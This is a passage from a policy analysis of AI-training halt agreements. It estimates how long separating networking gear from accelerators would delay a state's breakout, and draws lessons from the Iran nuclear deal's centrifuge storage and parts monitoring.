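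Splitting the chips into independent pods might recover some of the time lost to slower links. In Google's simulation of 150,000 chips that each fail once a year on average, ordinary training did useful work 88% of the time, even when it could continue on the remaining chips after a failure. Using sixteen independent pods raised this to 99%. The failures were simulated, and the real experiments used on the order of a thousand chips.

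### Hundreds of pods and sparse models

Nobody has published a low-communication run with close to 782 pods. If each pod processed as many tokens per step as in Meta's run, one step across the cluster would cover about 100 million tokens, six times Meta's figure. Larger batches eventually stop improving the model in proportion to the extra work, and infrequent exchanges between pods could make this worse. Batch size would also be a problem on a full-speed network, but engineers would have more freedom to build fewer, larger pods.

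The method used for Covenant-72B would also need changes. Each group downloads the updates of every other group, which is manageable with 20 groups. For Llama 3.1 405B, a compressed update would be about 11 gigabytes, so each pod would have to download 8.6 terabytes from 781 others. That would take over 11 minutes on a 100G link, while the 30 steps between exchanges take about three minutes. Engineers could average the updates in smaller groups first, but they would have to develop and test this.

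Many recent models also need more communication than Llama for the same amount of calculation. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* puts its gradients at 1.34 terabytes, so an exchange over a 100G link would take about 107 seconds. If calculation time falls in proportion to the parameters in use, a 128-chip pod would finish 100 steps in about 57 seconds, and the exchange would nearly triple the training time. Compressing the updates 100-fold would cut the added time to about 2%. Such models also send tokens back and forth among dozens of accelerators within each layer, which suits a 72-accelerator rack but would be difficult for H100 servers joined by single 100G links. The servers' owner could train a model like Llama 3.1 405B instead, but it would need more computing to reach the same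 quality.

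## The Iran nuclear deal: storing machines and watching the making of parts

A government that wanted to reconnect its accelerators could take the networking equipment back out of storage, buy new equipment or make do with older equipment. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran faced a similar problem. It put thousands of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, into monitored storage and let inspectors monitor how Iran made centrifuge parts and what it bought abroad. One aim was to keep Iran at least a year away from enough material for a bomb. Iran kept to the limits for about three years after they took effect in January 2016 and then gradually abandoned them, so the deal is useful evidence about both compliance and breakout.

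### The store at Natanz

Enrichment plants connect centrifuges into cascades of roughly 170 machines. Before the deal, Iran had over 16,000 centrifuges at Natanz, its main plant. Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* says that about 10,000 IR-1s, the oldest model, and 1,000 more advanced IR-2ms went into storage. The deal, which the UN Security Council (2015) endorsed, allowed 5,060 IR-1s at Natanz and 1,044 at a smaller plant, Fordow. Surplus machines from Fordow went to the same storage site.

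Iran also had to remove the pipework, the valves and the frequency inverters that control a centrifuge's speed. At Fordow, the equipment to be removed included cabling, control cabinets and vacuum pumps. A separation agreement could similarly require removing the fibre and racks along with the switches and transceivers. To rebuild the network, technicians would have to lay all 300,000 links of the 400G example again, which would take much longer than plugging new modules into old fibre.

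The store was in Hall B of the Natanz plant itself, so Iran would not have to move the machines far to reinstall them. The safeguard was early detection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the UN. The IAEA could monitor the store continuously for 15 years, enter the buildings every day and use electronic seals that reported their own status. A network with 350,000 transceivers, stored in crates of 500, would need 700 seals, which is not many by the IAEA's standards. It has more than 23,000 at nuclear facilities, according to Scher and colleagues.

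Iran could take an IR-1 out of storage only to replace a failed IR-1, after the IAEA had confirmed the failure. For the first ten years, it could not make new IR-1s until the stored stock fell to 500, and then only as fast as machines were breaking. There were about two stored IR-1s for every one running at Natanz, so Iran had no legitimate need for a production line for a long time. A separation agreement could copy this rule by letting the owner swap dead transceivers from its ordinary data centres for sealed ones, a crate at a time. The owner would then have less reason to buy new modules, and large orders would look more suspicious.

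### Rotors, bellows and foreign purchases

The hardest part of a centrifuge to make is the rotor, a thin-walled tube that has to spin extremely fast without bursting. In some designs the rotor consists of several tubes joined by bellows, which let it flex as it speeds up. The deal provided for monitoring rotor tubes and bellows for 20 years, five years longer than the stored centrifuges. Iran had to give the IAEA an inventory of all its tubes and bellows, including those inside finished centrifuges, and inspectors could count and number them.

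Iran also had to declare the equipment for making these parts: flow-forming machines, which press metal into thin tubes; filament-winding machines, which wind carbon fibre; and mandrels, the forms around which both kinds of machine shape a tube. The IAEA could put cameras and seals on this equipment. After eight years, Iran could build up to 200 centrifuges a year of each of two advanced types, but without rotors until the end of year ten. A centrifuge cannot enrich uranium without a rotor, so withholding that one part was enough to keep the new machines out of use.

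Iran's foreign purchases of listed goods went through an approved channel. A government whose companies wanted to sell these goods had to submit a proposal naming the item, exporter, importer and intended use. The rules covered dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses, even when the buyer was a civilian business. A working group of the deal's parties had up to 30 working days to decide, and one objection was usually enough to block a sale. The Security Council gave the final approval, and the exporting country could check afterwards how Iran was using the goods.

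This monitoring was cheap for the inspectors. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) puts the cost of checking Iran's commitments, including the broader inspection rights it had accepted, at €10.4 million a year. The networking equipment in the 400G example would cost at least $210 million at full capacity.

### What Iran built after the limits lapsed

The United States withdrew from the deal in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. It stopped implementing its commitments altogether in February 2021. The IAEA's monitoring equipment stayed in place, but the agency could not get proper access to it. The International Crisis Group quotes the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, warning that the agency was losing its "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record that lets inspectors account for every item. Iran removed the equipment in June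 2022.

Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants and count the installed machines. By June 2025 the plants held more than 20,000 centrifuges in 125 cascades, compared with the 6,104 centrifuges the deal had allowed. Iran had therefore added nearly 14,000 machines in about six years, or 2,300 a year on average.

Most of the centrifuges in the 125 cascades cannot have come from the store. Only about 42 cascades contained IR-1s, six more than under the deal. The other 83 held about 13,000 newer models, but the store had contained little more than 1,000 of those. Iran must therefore have built roughly 12,000 more, each able to enrich uranium several times as fast as an IR-1. Even a perfectly secure store would have done little to slow this expansion.

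The IAEA meanwhile lost track of how many centrifuges, rotors and bellows Iran was making, and says it can never restore that knowledge. It could count the machines in the enrichment halls but not any that Iran kept in reserve. The gap became more serious on 12 June 2025, when Iran announced a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear sites and the visit never took place.

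The attacks, which the United States joined, damaged the enrichment plants and hit centrifuge workshops in Tehran, Karaj and Isfahan. Some centrifuges probably survived, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026) reported in June that the IAEA still could not describe the status of Iran's centrifuges and related equipment.

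Monitoring parts could not physically prevent Iran from making more. It would have shown other governments how fast the stock was growing and given them time to respond, but only while Iran let the inspectors in. Monitoring networking equipment would have the same weakness.

### Rotors and transceivers compared

Centrifuge rotors have almost no use outside enrichment, and Iran made them in a few workshops. Transceivers go into every large data centre and telephone network, and the 350,000 in the 400G example are about 0.3% of the fast modules shipped in 2025 or forecast to ship in 2026. An inventory that missed 1% of those modules would leave out enough to build three such networks.

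Making 12,000 centrifuges took several years, which also gave inspectors in Iran time to notice a build-up. Networking equipment can be made and installed much faster. Under the deal, resolving a dispute between Iran and the IAEA over access to a suspicious site could take 24 days. At the 2026 rate, the world's factories would make enough transceivers in that time for ten of the 800G example networks. xAI started training 19 days after its first rack arrived. An agreement that relied on watching networking equipment would need inspections within a day or two.

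The purchasing channel is even harder to copy, because it depended on other countries controlling exports to Iran. The most important parties to a halt on AI training would be the United States and China, which could requisition much of the equipment at home. A channel could still cover parts that cross between the two countries, such as American signal processors shipped to China. It would work better against other countries, which have to import nearly everything.

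### Which parts to watch

An agreement could track the scarcer parts inside the network instead of finished transceivers, as the IAEA tracked rotors. The table compares the options for the 400G example.

| Item | Number needed | Main suppliers | How a state could avoid the watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch chips | 3,906 | Four large designers outside China, mostly using TSMC | Use Chinese chips, stocks or switches from ordinary data centres |
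| Signal processors | 350,000 | Broadcom and Marvell | Use linear modules, which need none |
| Lasers | Up to 2.4 million | Several American, Japanese and Chinese companies | Use short-range modules with cheaper lasers |
| Finished transceivers | 350,000 | Dozens of manufacturers | Split the order or take used modules |

Signal processors have the fewest suppliers, but switch chips are probably the better choice. Inspectors would have far fewer items to follow, and a large cluster of H100s needs switches.

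A single cluster's switches would also stand out more in the sales figures than its transceivers. The million 1.6T ports shipped in the third quarter of 2026 correspond to about 16,000 of the newest switch chips, at 64 ports per chip. The 2,344 chips in the 800G example would be 15% of that number, and its 400,000 transceivers would be about 2.5% of a quarter's output of 800G and faster modules.

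Another advantage is the small number of factories. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fewer than two dozen plants made chips with features below 14 nanometres in 2023, and argues that this makes a registry of AI chips more workable than one for goods made in many factories. The fastest switch chips and signal processors come from the same kind of plant. If inspectors were already counting accelerators at TSMC, they could also record switch chips and track them to the companies that build switches.

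At 30 working chips per wafer, the cautious figure used above for Chinese production, the 400G example would need about 130 wafers. Inspectors would have to rely on the factory's records to find such a small batch. But a new batch takes up to six months to make, so if a state had to order one, inspectors would have several months' warning.

China would be the largest gap, because inspectors would need access to the factories that make Chinese switch chips. The Chinese government might allow this access if it had already agreed to inspections of accelerator production.

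Suppliers could also report large orders, for example more than 200 fast switches or 20,000 transceivers for one buyer in a quarter. A state could evade this rule by splitting its purchases among many companies or by buying through an intermediary, as Huawei did with Sophgo. Inspectors would therefore need the power to check the equipment by visiting the declared site and counting it, similar to the checks on dual-use goods in Iran.

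None of these measures would catch equipment that companies already own, so cloud companies and distributors would have to declare their stocks at the start, as Iran did with its rotors. The measures would also do little about slower networks. The design described earlier, with one 100G link for each H100 server, needs as few as 74 modern switches, which an ordinary cloud company could buy without attracting attention.

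### The burden on ordinary trade

Requiring approval for every sale, as the deal did for Iran, would be impractical. The deal's approval channel received only a few dozen proposals in its first three years. If the average transceiver order were for 1,000 modules, the 63 million modules forecast for 2026 would require 63,000 orders, or about 250 every working day. Hospitals, banks and telephone companies would have to wait for permission to expand or repair their networks, even though few of them could contribute much to a training cluster.

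Reports would be much less disruptive than permits. Four chip designers could report their monthly deliveries to each switch maker, and the switch makers could report large sales to each final buyer. Sales below the threshold would go ahead as usual. Even a permit for very large orders might add little delay during a shortage, since the 30 working days could pass while the order waited in the queue. Delays would be more harmful after the shortage ended, or when a company urgently needed parts after a fire or flood.

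Companies would also object to revealing their customers, because monthly deliveries of switch chips show which cloud companies are expanding and how fast. Rivals and intelligence agencies would like to know this, so the inspectorate would have to keep the data confidential. The Iran deal's working group also kept commercial information confidential, but for one country's purchases rather than a whole industry's.

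### Whether watching accelerators is enough

Most proposals for AI agreements would monitor the supply of accelerators but not of networking equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals and sorts their supply measures into categories such as export controls, production caps and inspections of chip factories. None of the categories is for switches or transceivers, though five of the eight proposals would limit the bandwidth or delay of connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart warned about the supply chain for interconnect equipment, but their concern was tampering with approved cables. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow network traffic to be measured at monitored sites, which would not reveal spare equipment elsewhere.

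*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, comes closest to addressing the problem. It points out that an operator could easily reconfigure a network that limits bandwidth, so inspectors would have to monitor the network comprehensively. It suggests monitoring each cluster's physical configuration, which works only while inspectors have access.

The main argument for concentrating on accelerators is their much narrower supply chain. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. If tracking failed, governments could stop accelerator production altogether, whereas stopping transceiver production would damage the internet within a few years as equipment wore out.

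Scher and Thiergart give another reason when they argue that inspectors should track chips rather than data centres. More than 80% of data centre power goes to uses other than AI, so inspectors who watched every data centre would spend most of their time on irrelevant sites. The same objection applies to tracking networking gear. If inspectors are present wherever there are accelerators, they will also see anyone installing new switches, whoever made them.

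This argument is convincing while the inspectors are there, but separation is meant to slow a state that has told them to leave. Its accelerators are already in its data centres, and knowing where they are does nothing to delay training. The delay then depends on whether the state has a second network ready. The IAEA was in a similar position from 2021 to 2025, when it could count Iran's installed centrifuges but not the ones in reserve. Reports on switch chips would at least make it harder to build up a reserve unnoticed before a breakout.

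The reports might also help inspectors find hidden accelerators. *How to Catch a GPU* cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed another 1.1 million to China without identifying the companies, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to small or unknown owners. Someone who secretly connected 100,000 of these chips at full speed would need thousands of switches. Smaller hidden sites would be much harder to find this way, especially if they trained models together over slow links. Harack and colleagues assume that such training will work with little loss of efficiency. If so, records of fast switches would miss many of the sites inspectors were looking for.

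Adding switch chips to an existing system for tracking accelerators would still be worthwhile, because inspectors would already be at many of the same factories and would have to track only a few thousand more chips per cluster. Tracking every transceiver would cost far more and probably still miss the fraction of a percent that a state needs.

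## How many weeks of delay separation adds

Unless a state has kept a hidden reserve, it has to get a network into its data centre before it can resume frontier training. The delay that separation adds is the time this takes, less the time the state would have needed anyway:

Added delay = shorter of retrieval time and replacement time + installation time − restart time

Retrieval time is the wait until the sealed equipment is back at the data centre, and replacement time is the wait until enough substitutes have arrived. Installation includes mounting, cabling and testing. Restart time applies to a cluster that kept its network. Engineers would still have to stop its inference jobs, load the training software and data, and check that everything works together.

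Replacement time depends on whichever part arrives last. For each type of part:

Time for one part = order handling + quantity needed ÷ daily output the state can claim + shipping

Adding up the steps slightly overstates the delay, because technicians can install early deliveries while a factory makes the rest.

### World output

At the rate TrendForce forecast for 2026, 63 million modules a year, the world's factories would make the 250,000 switch modules in the 400G example in about a day and a half. Shipment counts give similar results. Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Doubles to $7.7 Billion in 1Q26* (2026) reports almost 20 million modules of 400G and above in the first quarter, most of them 800G. At that rate, 250,000 modules of 800G would take a little over two days at most. Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Surpasses $19B in 2025* (2026) reports over 42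 million modules for 2025. That is well below Vallo's figure of more than 55 million, but it is still about 350,000 modules every three days.

Lasers take about as long. The example needs up to 2.4 million of them, and *Estimated overall monthly production capacity of EML and CW-DFB LD*, a news item on TrendForce research, estimates world production capacity at 50.7 million a month in 2026.

Switches could take longer. A 400G network built from the newest chips needs about 1,950 of them, or 11 days of output at the third-quarter 2026 rate. Makers also still produce older 51.2-terabit switches. The 3,906 switches in the example are worth only one or two days of world sales of data centre Ethernet switches.

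### Three states in two markets

No government can claim the whole world's output, so the estimates below cover China, the United States without Chinese supply, and a state with no makers of its own. Each has 100,000 accelerators with 400G connections and wants to rebuild the full network. In the tight market of late 2026, other customers have already ordered almost everything that factories can make. TrendForce's *Global AI Optical Transceiver Market to Reach US$26 Billion in 2026* (2026) identifies component shortages as the main limit on new capacity, so a government that needed modules quickly would have to take other customers' modules. In the slack market, a halt on building has left production lines idle and warehouses full.

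If the fibre is still in place, installation takes an assumed 7 to 21 days, close to the 19 days xAI needed from its first rack to its first training. Restarting an intact cluster takes an assumed three days. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a halt that left the hardware untouched, after an unreleased model reached a "Critical" cybersecurity risk level. A two-week pause suggests restarting takes days rather than weeks.

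**China.** Innolight and Eoptolink make many of their modules in Thailand. If Beijing could claim only a third of their combined output, it would have all 350,000 modules in 10 to 21 days. Modules from other Chinese makers would shorten this. Bu reports that managers interviewed by Goldman Sachs expect demand within China to exceed 50 million modules, mostly 800G and 400G. If this is a yearly figure, Chinese buyers would take 350,000 modules in under three days, and Beijing might not have to divert exports. The earlier estimate of several months, based on Innolight's domestic sales alone, would then be far too long for the country as a whole.

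There should also be enough signal processors for one cluster. Bu reports that a single Chinese company, Dongshan Precision, has secured ten million for 2027. Two weeks of that supply would be enough if it arrived before the US government stopped deliveries.

Switches are more likely than transceivers to delay China, because it makes few 51.2-terabit models. The government could collect Broadcom-based switches from state data centres and take what Huawei, ZTE and others had in production. This would take an estimated two to five weeks in a tight market and one to two weeks in a slack one.

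**The United States.** American companies have good access to switches and lasers. James (2026), in *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material*, writes that Lumentum and Coherent hold most of the world's indium phosphide capacity, but according to the news item on laser capacity, the three largest makers are Broadcom, Lumentum and Sumitomo Electric, with 55% between them. The two sources may cover different products, but American companies have a large share in both.

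Obtaining the modules would take the longest. If the US government could claim half the output of Coherent, Lumentum and Applied Optoelectronics, it would need 22 to 47 days to get 350,000 modules. In a slack market, it could collect unused modules from American cloud companies, which is assumed to take 5 to 14 days.

**A state with no makers** has to wait its turn. Arista reported lead times of up to 52 weeks for switch parts in late 2025, and the wait for lasers has since grown. According to 金融界's *订单排到2029年！光通信巨头：缺口高达70%，看不到尽头* (2026), Lumentum's chief executive said in October 2026 that the company had sold its output into early 2029 and that about 70% of the demand for some of its products would go unmet in 2027.

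The low end of the estimate is 13 weeks because a rich buyer might persuade another customer to give up a delivery. In a slack market, ordinary delivery might take two to six weeks. If the main suppliers enforced the agreement, neither figure would apply, and the state would have to rely on smugglers, its own telecom networks or the sealed store.

| Case | Order handling (days) | Slowest part (days) | Shipping (days) | Installation less restart (days) | Added delay |
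|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, tight market | 3–7 | 14–35 (switches) | 1–3 | 4–18 | 3–9 weeks |
| China, slack market | 3–7 | 7–14 (switches) | 1–3 | 4–18 | 2–6 weeks |
| United States, tight market | 5–10 | 22–47 (transceivers) | 2–5 | 4–18 | 5–11 weeks |
| United States, slack market | 5–10 | 5–14 (either) | 2–5 | 4–18 | 2–7 weeks |
| No makers, tight market | 7–14 | 91–364 (either) | 5–10 | 4–18 | 15–58 weeks |
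| No makers, slack market | 7–14 | 14–42 (either) | 5–10 | 4–18 | 4–12 weeks |
| Any state that can reach its sealed store | None | 1–4 (retrieval) | Included | 4–18 | 1–3 weeks |

The first six rows assume that the store is abroad or too well guarded to open quickly. If a state kept its sealed equipment on its own territory, as Iran did at Natanz, the last row would apply regardless of market conditions.

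The quantities in this estimate are much better known than the times.

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Modules and switches needed | Calculated from standard network layouts |
| World shipments of modules | Measured for 2025 and early 2026, forecast for all of 2026 |
| Sales of each transceiver maker | Measured, by market research firms |
| Share of output a government could claim | Assumed: a third in China, half in the United States |
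| Time to gather switches in China | Assumed |
| Time to collect unused stock in a slack market | Assumed |
| Queue for a state with no makers | 52 weeks is a reported lead time, 13 weeks is assumed |
| Order handling and shipping | Assumed |
| Installation | Assumed, with xAI's 19 days as a guide |
| Restart of an intact cluster | Assumed |

The low end of each range adds up all the low values and the high end adds up all the high ones, so the true delay is more likely to be near the middle. Washington could also take modules from ordinary data centres, which would make the delay shorter than the tight-market row shows.

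### Cabling on either route

Technicians have to mount and connect the switches wherever they come from. Installation takes 4 to 18 days, and faster purchasing doesn't shorten it, so the time in every row of the table is at least as long as installation takes.

The drafters of an agreement could lengthen the minimum delay by having inspectors remove the fibre too. If one technician needs 10 to 20 minutes to lay, clean and test a link, 300,000 links take 50,000 to 100,000 hours. A crew of 500 working eight-hour days would need 12 to 25 days, which adds roughly two to four weeks to each case. A government could cut this to between four and eight days with 1,500 technicians in three shifts, but it would have to find and train them first. A hurried crew would probably also cause more of the faulty links that Khashab and colleagues describe in new clusters.

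For comparison, Epoch AI assumes that a data centre starts operating 150 days after its roof is completed. That period includes interior work and rack installation as well as the network, so reconnecting a finished hall should take far less time.

### What changes the answer most

For most states, buying ahead reduces the delay most. In any market, a state that had already spent $210–550 million on a second network could go straight to installation and lose only 4 to 18 days. Early buying is also normal in this industry. Bu reports that Innolight secures parts by investing in suppliers, paying in advance and signing long-term contracts. A government could hide a reserve among such contracts, for example by having a cloud company order more than it needs.

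Managers told Goldman Sachs that data centres were already using every module they shipped. If so, few hidden stocks exist today. But the managers had an interest in saying this, because investors worry that customers are ordering more than they need. Their statement is also too general to rule out a reserve of 350,000 modules, which would be less than 1% of a year's shipments. Finke (2026) raises a related problem in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. If an agreement had a fixed end date, AI developers who were confident that it would lapse could spend its last months preparing to speed up.

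A slower network would also shorten the delay. A network with one 100G link for each H100 server needs so few parts that a large country could take them from its own data centres. Assuming installation takes three to seven days, the added delay would be about one to three weeks. Training would then take at least 7–13% longer, or another 7 to 13 days for a 100-day run. The delay and the slower training would together add two to five weeks, less than half of what the United States would need for the full network in a tight market. A state could start with the slower network and add faster equipment as it arrived, though the low-communication training this requires is unproven at this scale.

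A shortage of switch chips would lengthen the delay. If production of the right chip had ended during a long halt and stocks had run out, making more would take half a year and bring the added delay to six to eight months, even for a government with priority.

The delay could be even longer if inspectors also removed the NVLink switches, which have no substitutes on the market. The delay to full-speed training would then depend only on how long it took to retrieve the switches. Drafters could make that almost as long as they liked by choosing where the switches are stored, if they accepted the harm to inference.

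A larger cluster would take longer to supply. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since Colossus, with 100,000 H100s, took the lead in September 2024. If the trend has continued, the largest data centre in December 2026 has the computing power of about 1.4 million H100s. Newer accelerators each count as several H100s, so such a site might have about 500,000 of them. With the same networking per accelerator, the United States would need four to eight months to get its modules in a tight market, instead of 22 to 47 days. The wait would be much shorter in a slack market, since 1.75 million modules are about ten days of the forecast output for 2026.

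Some designs need fewer modules. I-Connect007's *Google's High-Speed Interconnect Architecture to Push 800G+ Optical Transceiver Share Past 60%* cites a TrendForce projection that nearly 4 million of Google's AI chips will need over 6 million fast modules. That is about 1.5 per chip, compared with 3.5 in the 400G example. Google uses copper for short connections and joins racks through optical switches, which redirect light without converting it to electrical signals. These switches are more specialised than Ethernet switches, so a state with Google's chips might need fewer transceivers but find the switches harder to replace.

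### Building a data centre and giving notice

Separation delays China or the United States by less time than even the quickest data centre build takes. Finke, using data from Epoch AI, puts the quickest frontier build so far at about four months and the quickest planned build of a gigawatt site at 12 months. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years for a site to reach one gigawatt after construction starts. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that xAI's second Memphis site reached 200 megawatts in six months, while other large training clusters took around 15 months.

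The relative effect of the delay depends on how long the state's training run then takes. By the earlier arithmetic, 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 12 days, so a three-week delay would almost triple the time needed to finish it. The same delay would add only about a fifth to the time needed for a 100-day run.

Finke recommends that a party to an AI agreement give four months' notice before withdrawing. This comes from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre. The members need time to react before the data centre is finished, so Finke bases the notice period on the fastest known build. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. However, New START (the last nuclear arms treaty between the United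 States and Russia) and the Biological Weapons Convention require only three months.

The 2 to 11 weeks of delay in the table for China and the United States are shorter than any of these periods. Separation could still be useful if a state leaves without notice, since the other parties would get at least some of the time a lawful withdrawal would have given them. This is a realistic possibility, since Russia suspended its participation in New START before the treaty expired.

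The notice period and separation can also undermine each other. A state that gave notice could order a new network the same day and have it ready by the end of the four-month notice period, so separation would add no delay. To prevent this, an agreement would have to keep the seals in place and restrict large purchases until the period was over. But the other members' networks would also be sealed, and they could spend up to 11 weeks of the four months getting their own clusters working. In Finke's scenario, they need those four months to stay ahead of the country outside the agreement.

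### The effect on the other side's response

Gan's model has the same problem. In it, the window for responding to a secret advance is the time the country breaking the agreement needs to catch up, minus the time its rival needs to restart. Separation lengthens both times, so if it delays each country by a month, the effects roughly cancel. The gain mentioned at the beginning, about four more months of workable agreement for each month of delay, applies only if the rival can restart without the same delay.

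A country that had bought spare network equipment in advance could benefit from separation, because it would lose only the installation time while its law-abiding rival had to find a new network. In Gan's example, an agreement works until month 18.9 if the rival can restart at once, but only until month 14.8 if restarting takes one month and month 10.9 if it takes two. The United States could need one to two and a half months to restart in a tight market, so separation could shorten an agreement's life if only one side has a reserve.

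A store on each party's own territory would reduce this risk. Once inspectors confirmed a breach, the other party could lawfully break its own seals and have its network running in one to three weeks. A country with a secret reserve would then gain only the few days needed for retrieval. But a country without a reserve could also retrieve its equipment that quickly, so the longer delays in the table would no longer apply. Drafters would have to choose between slowing a breakout and speeding up the response.

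### When a few weeks matter

A few weeks matter most when the rivals are close. In Gan's main example, the follower needs 12 months to catch up at the start of a pause, so three more weeks would add only 6%. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would need 4.4 months, and three weeks would add 16%. Two years into a pause in which computing capacity kept growing, the same follower would need only 1.22 months. Three weeks would then add more than 50%, provided the rival could respond without a similar delay.

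The other parties also have to notice the breakout in time. The cheapest monitoring that deters cheating in Gan's example takes 31 months on average to find a secret advance, so it would have about a 2% chance of finding one in three extra weeks. Inspectors who visited every day would probably notice the first delivery of switches. Other governments could then use nearly all of the delay to stop exports of signal processors, start restoring their own networks or threaten sanctions while the state was still installing equipment.

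### Purchases as a warning

Separation might therefore help more by making a breakout visible than by slowing it. A state with an intact network could switch from inference to training through software alone, but after separation it would have to buy or retrieve thousands of switches and bring them into the building. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors jointly monitor data centre entrances and install cameras inside, which could show whether anyone was changing the limits on connections between chips. Satellites would be less useful, because reconnecting a finished building requires no construction work or new cooling equipment, the signs Epoch AI uses to track new data centres.

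Orders could give an earlier warning than deliveries. Publicly traded makers often announce large contracts, as Applied Optoelectronics did with its multi-year agreement in November 2026. But the company identified the buyer only as a "Tier-1 Hyperscale Datacenter Customer". Inspectors would need the buyer's name and the delivery address, so press releases could not replace confidential reports from suppliers.

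The market also affects how visible a purchase is. In a tight market, customers would notice if a government took modules they had ordered. Innolight's American customers, for example, would probably ask questions within days if Beijing diverted their deliveries. In a slack market, a state could draw on unused stock without inconveniencing anyone, so separation would delay it less and also give less warning.

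However, an order for one cluster looks ordinary while companies are still building. One customer of Applied Optoelectronics placed an order of similar value in 2026. If companies had stopped building AI data centres, few buyers would have a good reason to place such an order, and inspectors could check each one. Reports on large orders would therefore be most useful for detecting a breakout when demand is low, which is also when customers' complaints would be least likely to reveal one.

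Gan's example gives a rough idea of how much such warnings could help. In it, halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement workable until at least month 31.8 instead of month 18.9. A one-sided delay of nearly three months would have the same effect. Nobody knows whether reports on switches and transceivers would halve that cost, and they would not reveal a reserve that a state had bought before the reporting began.
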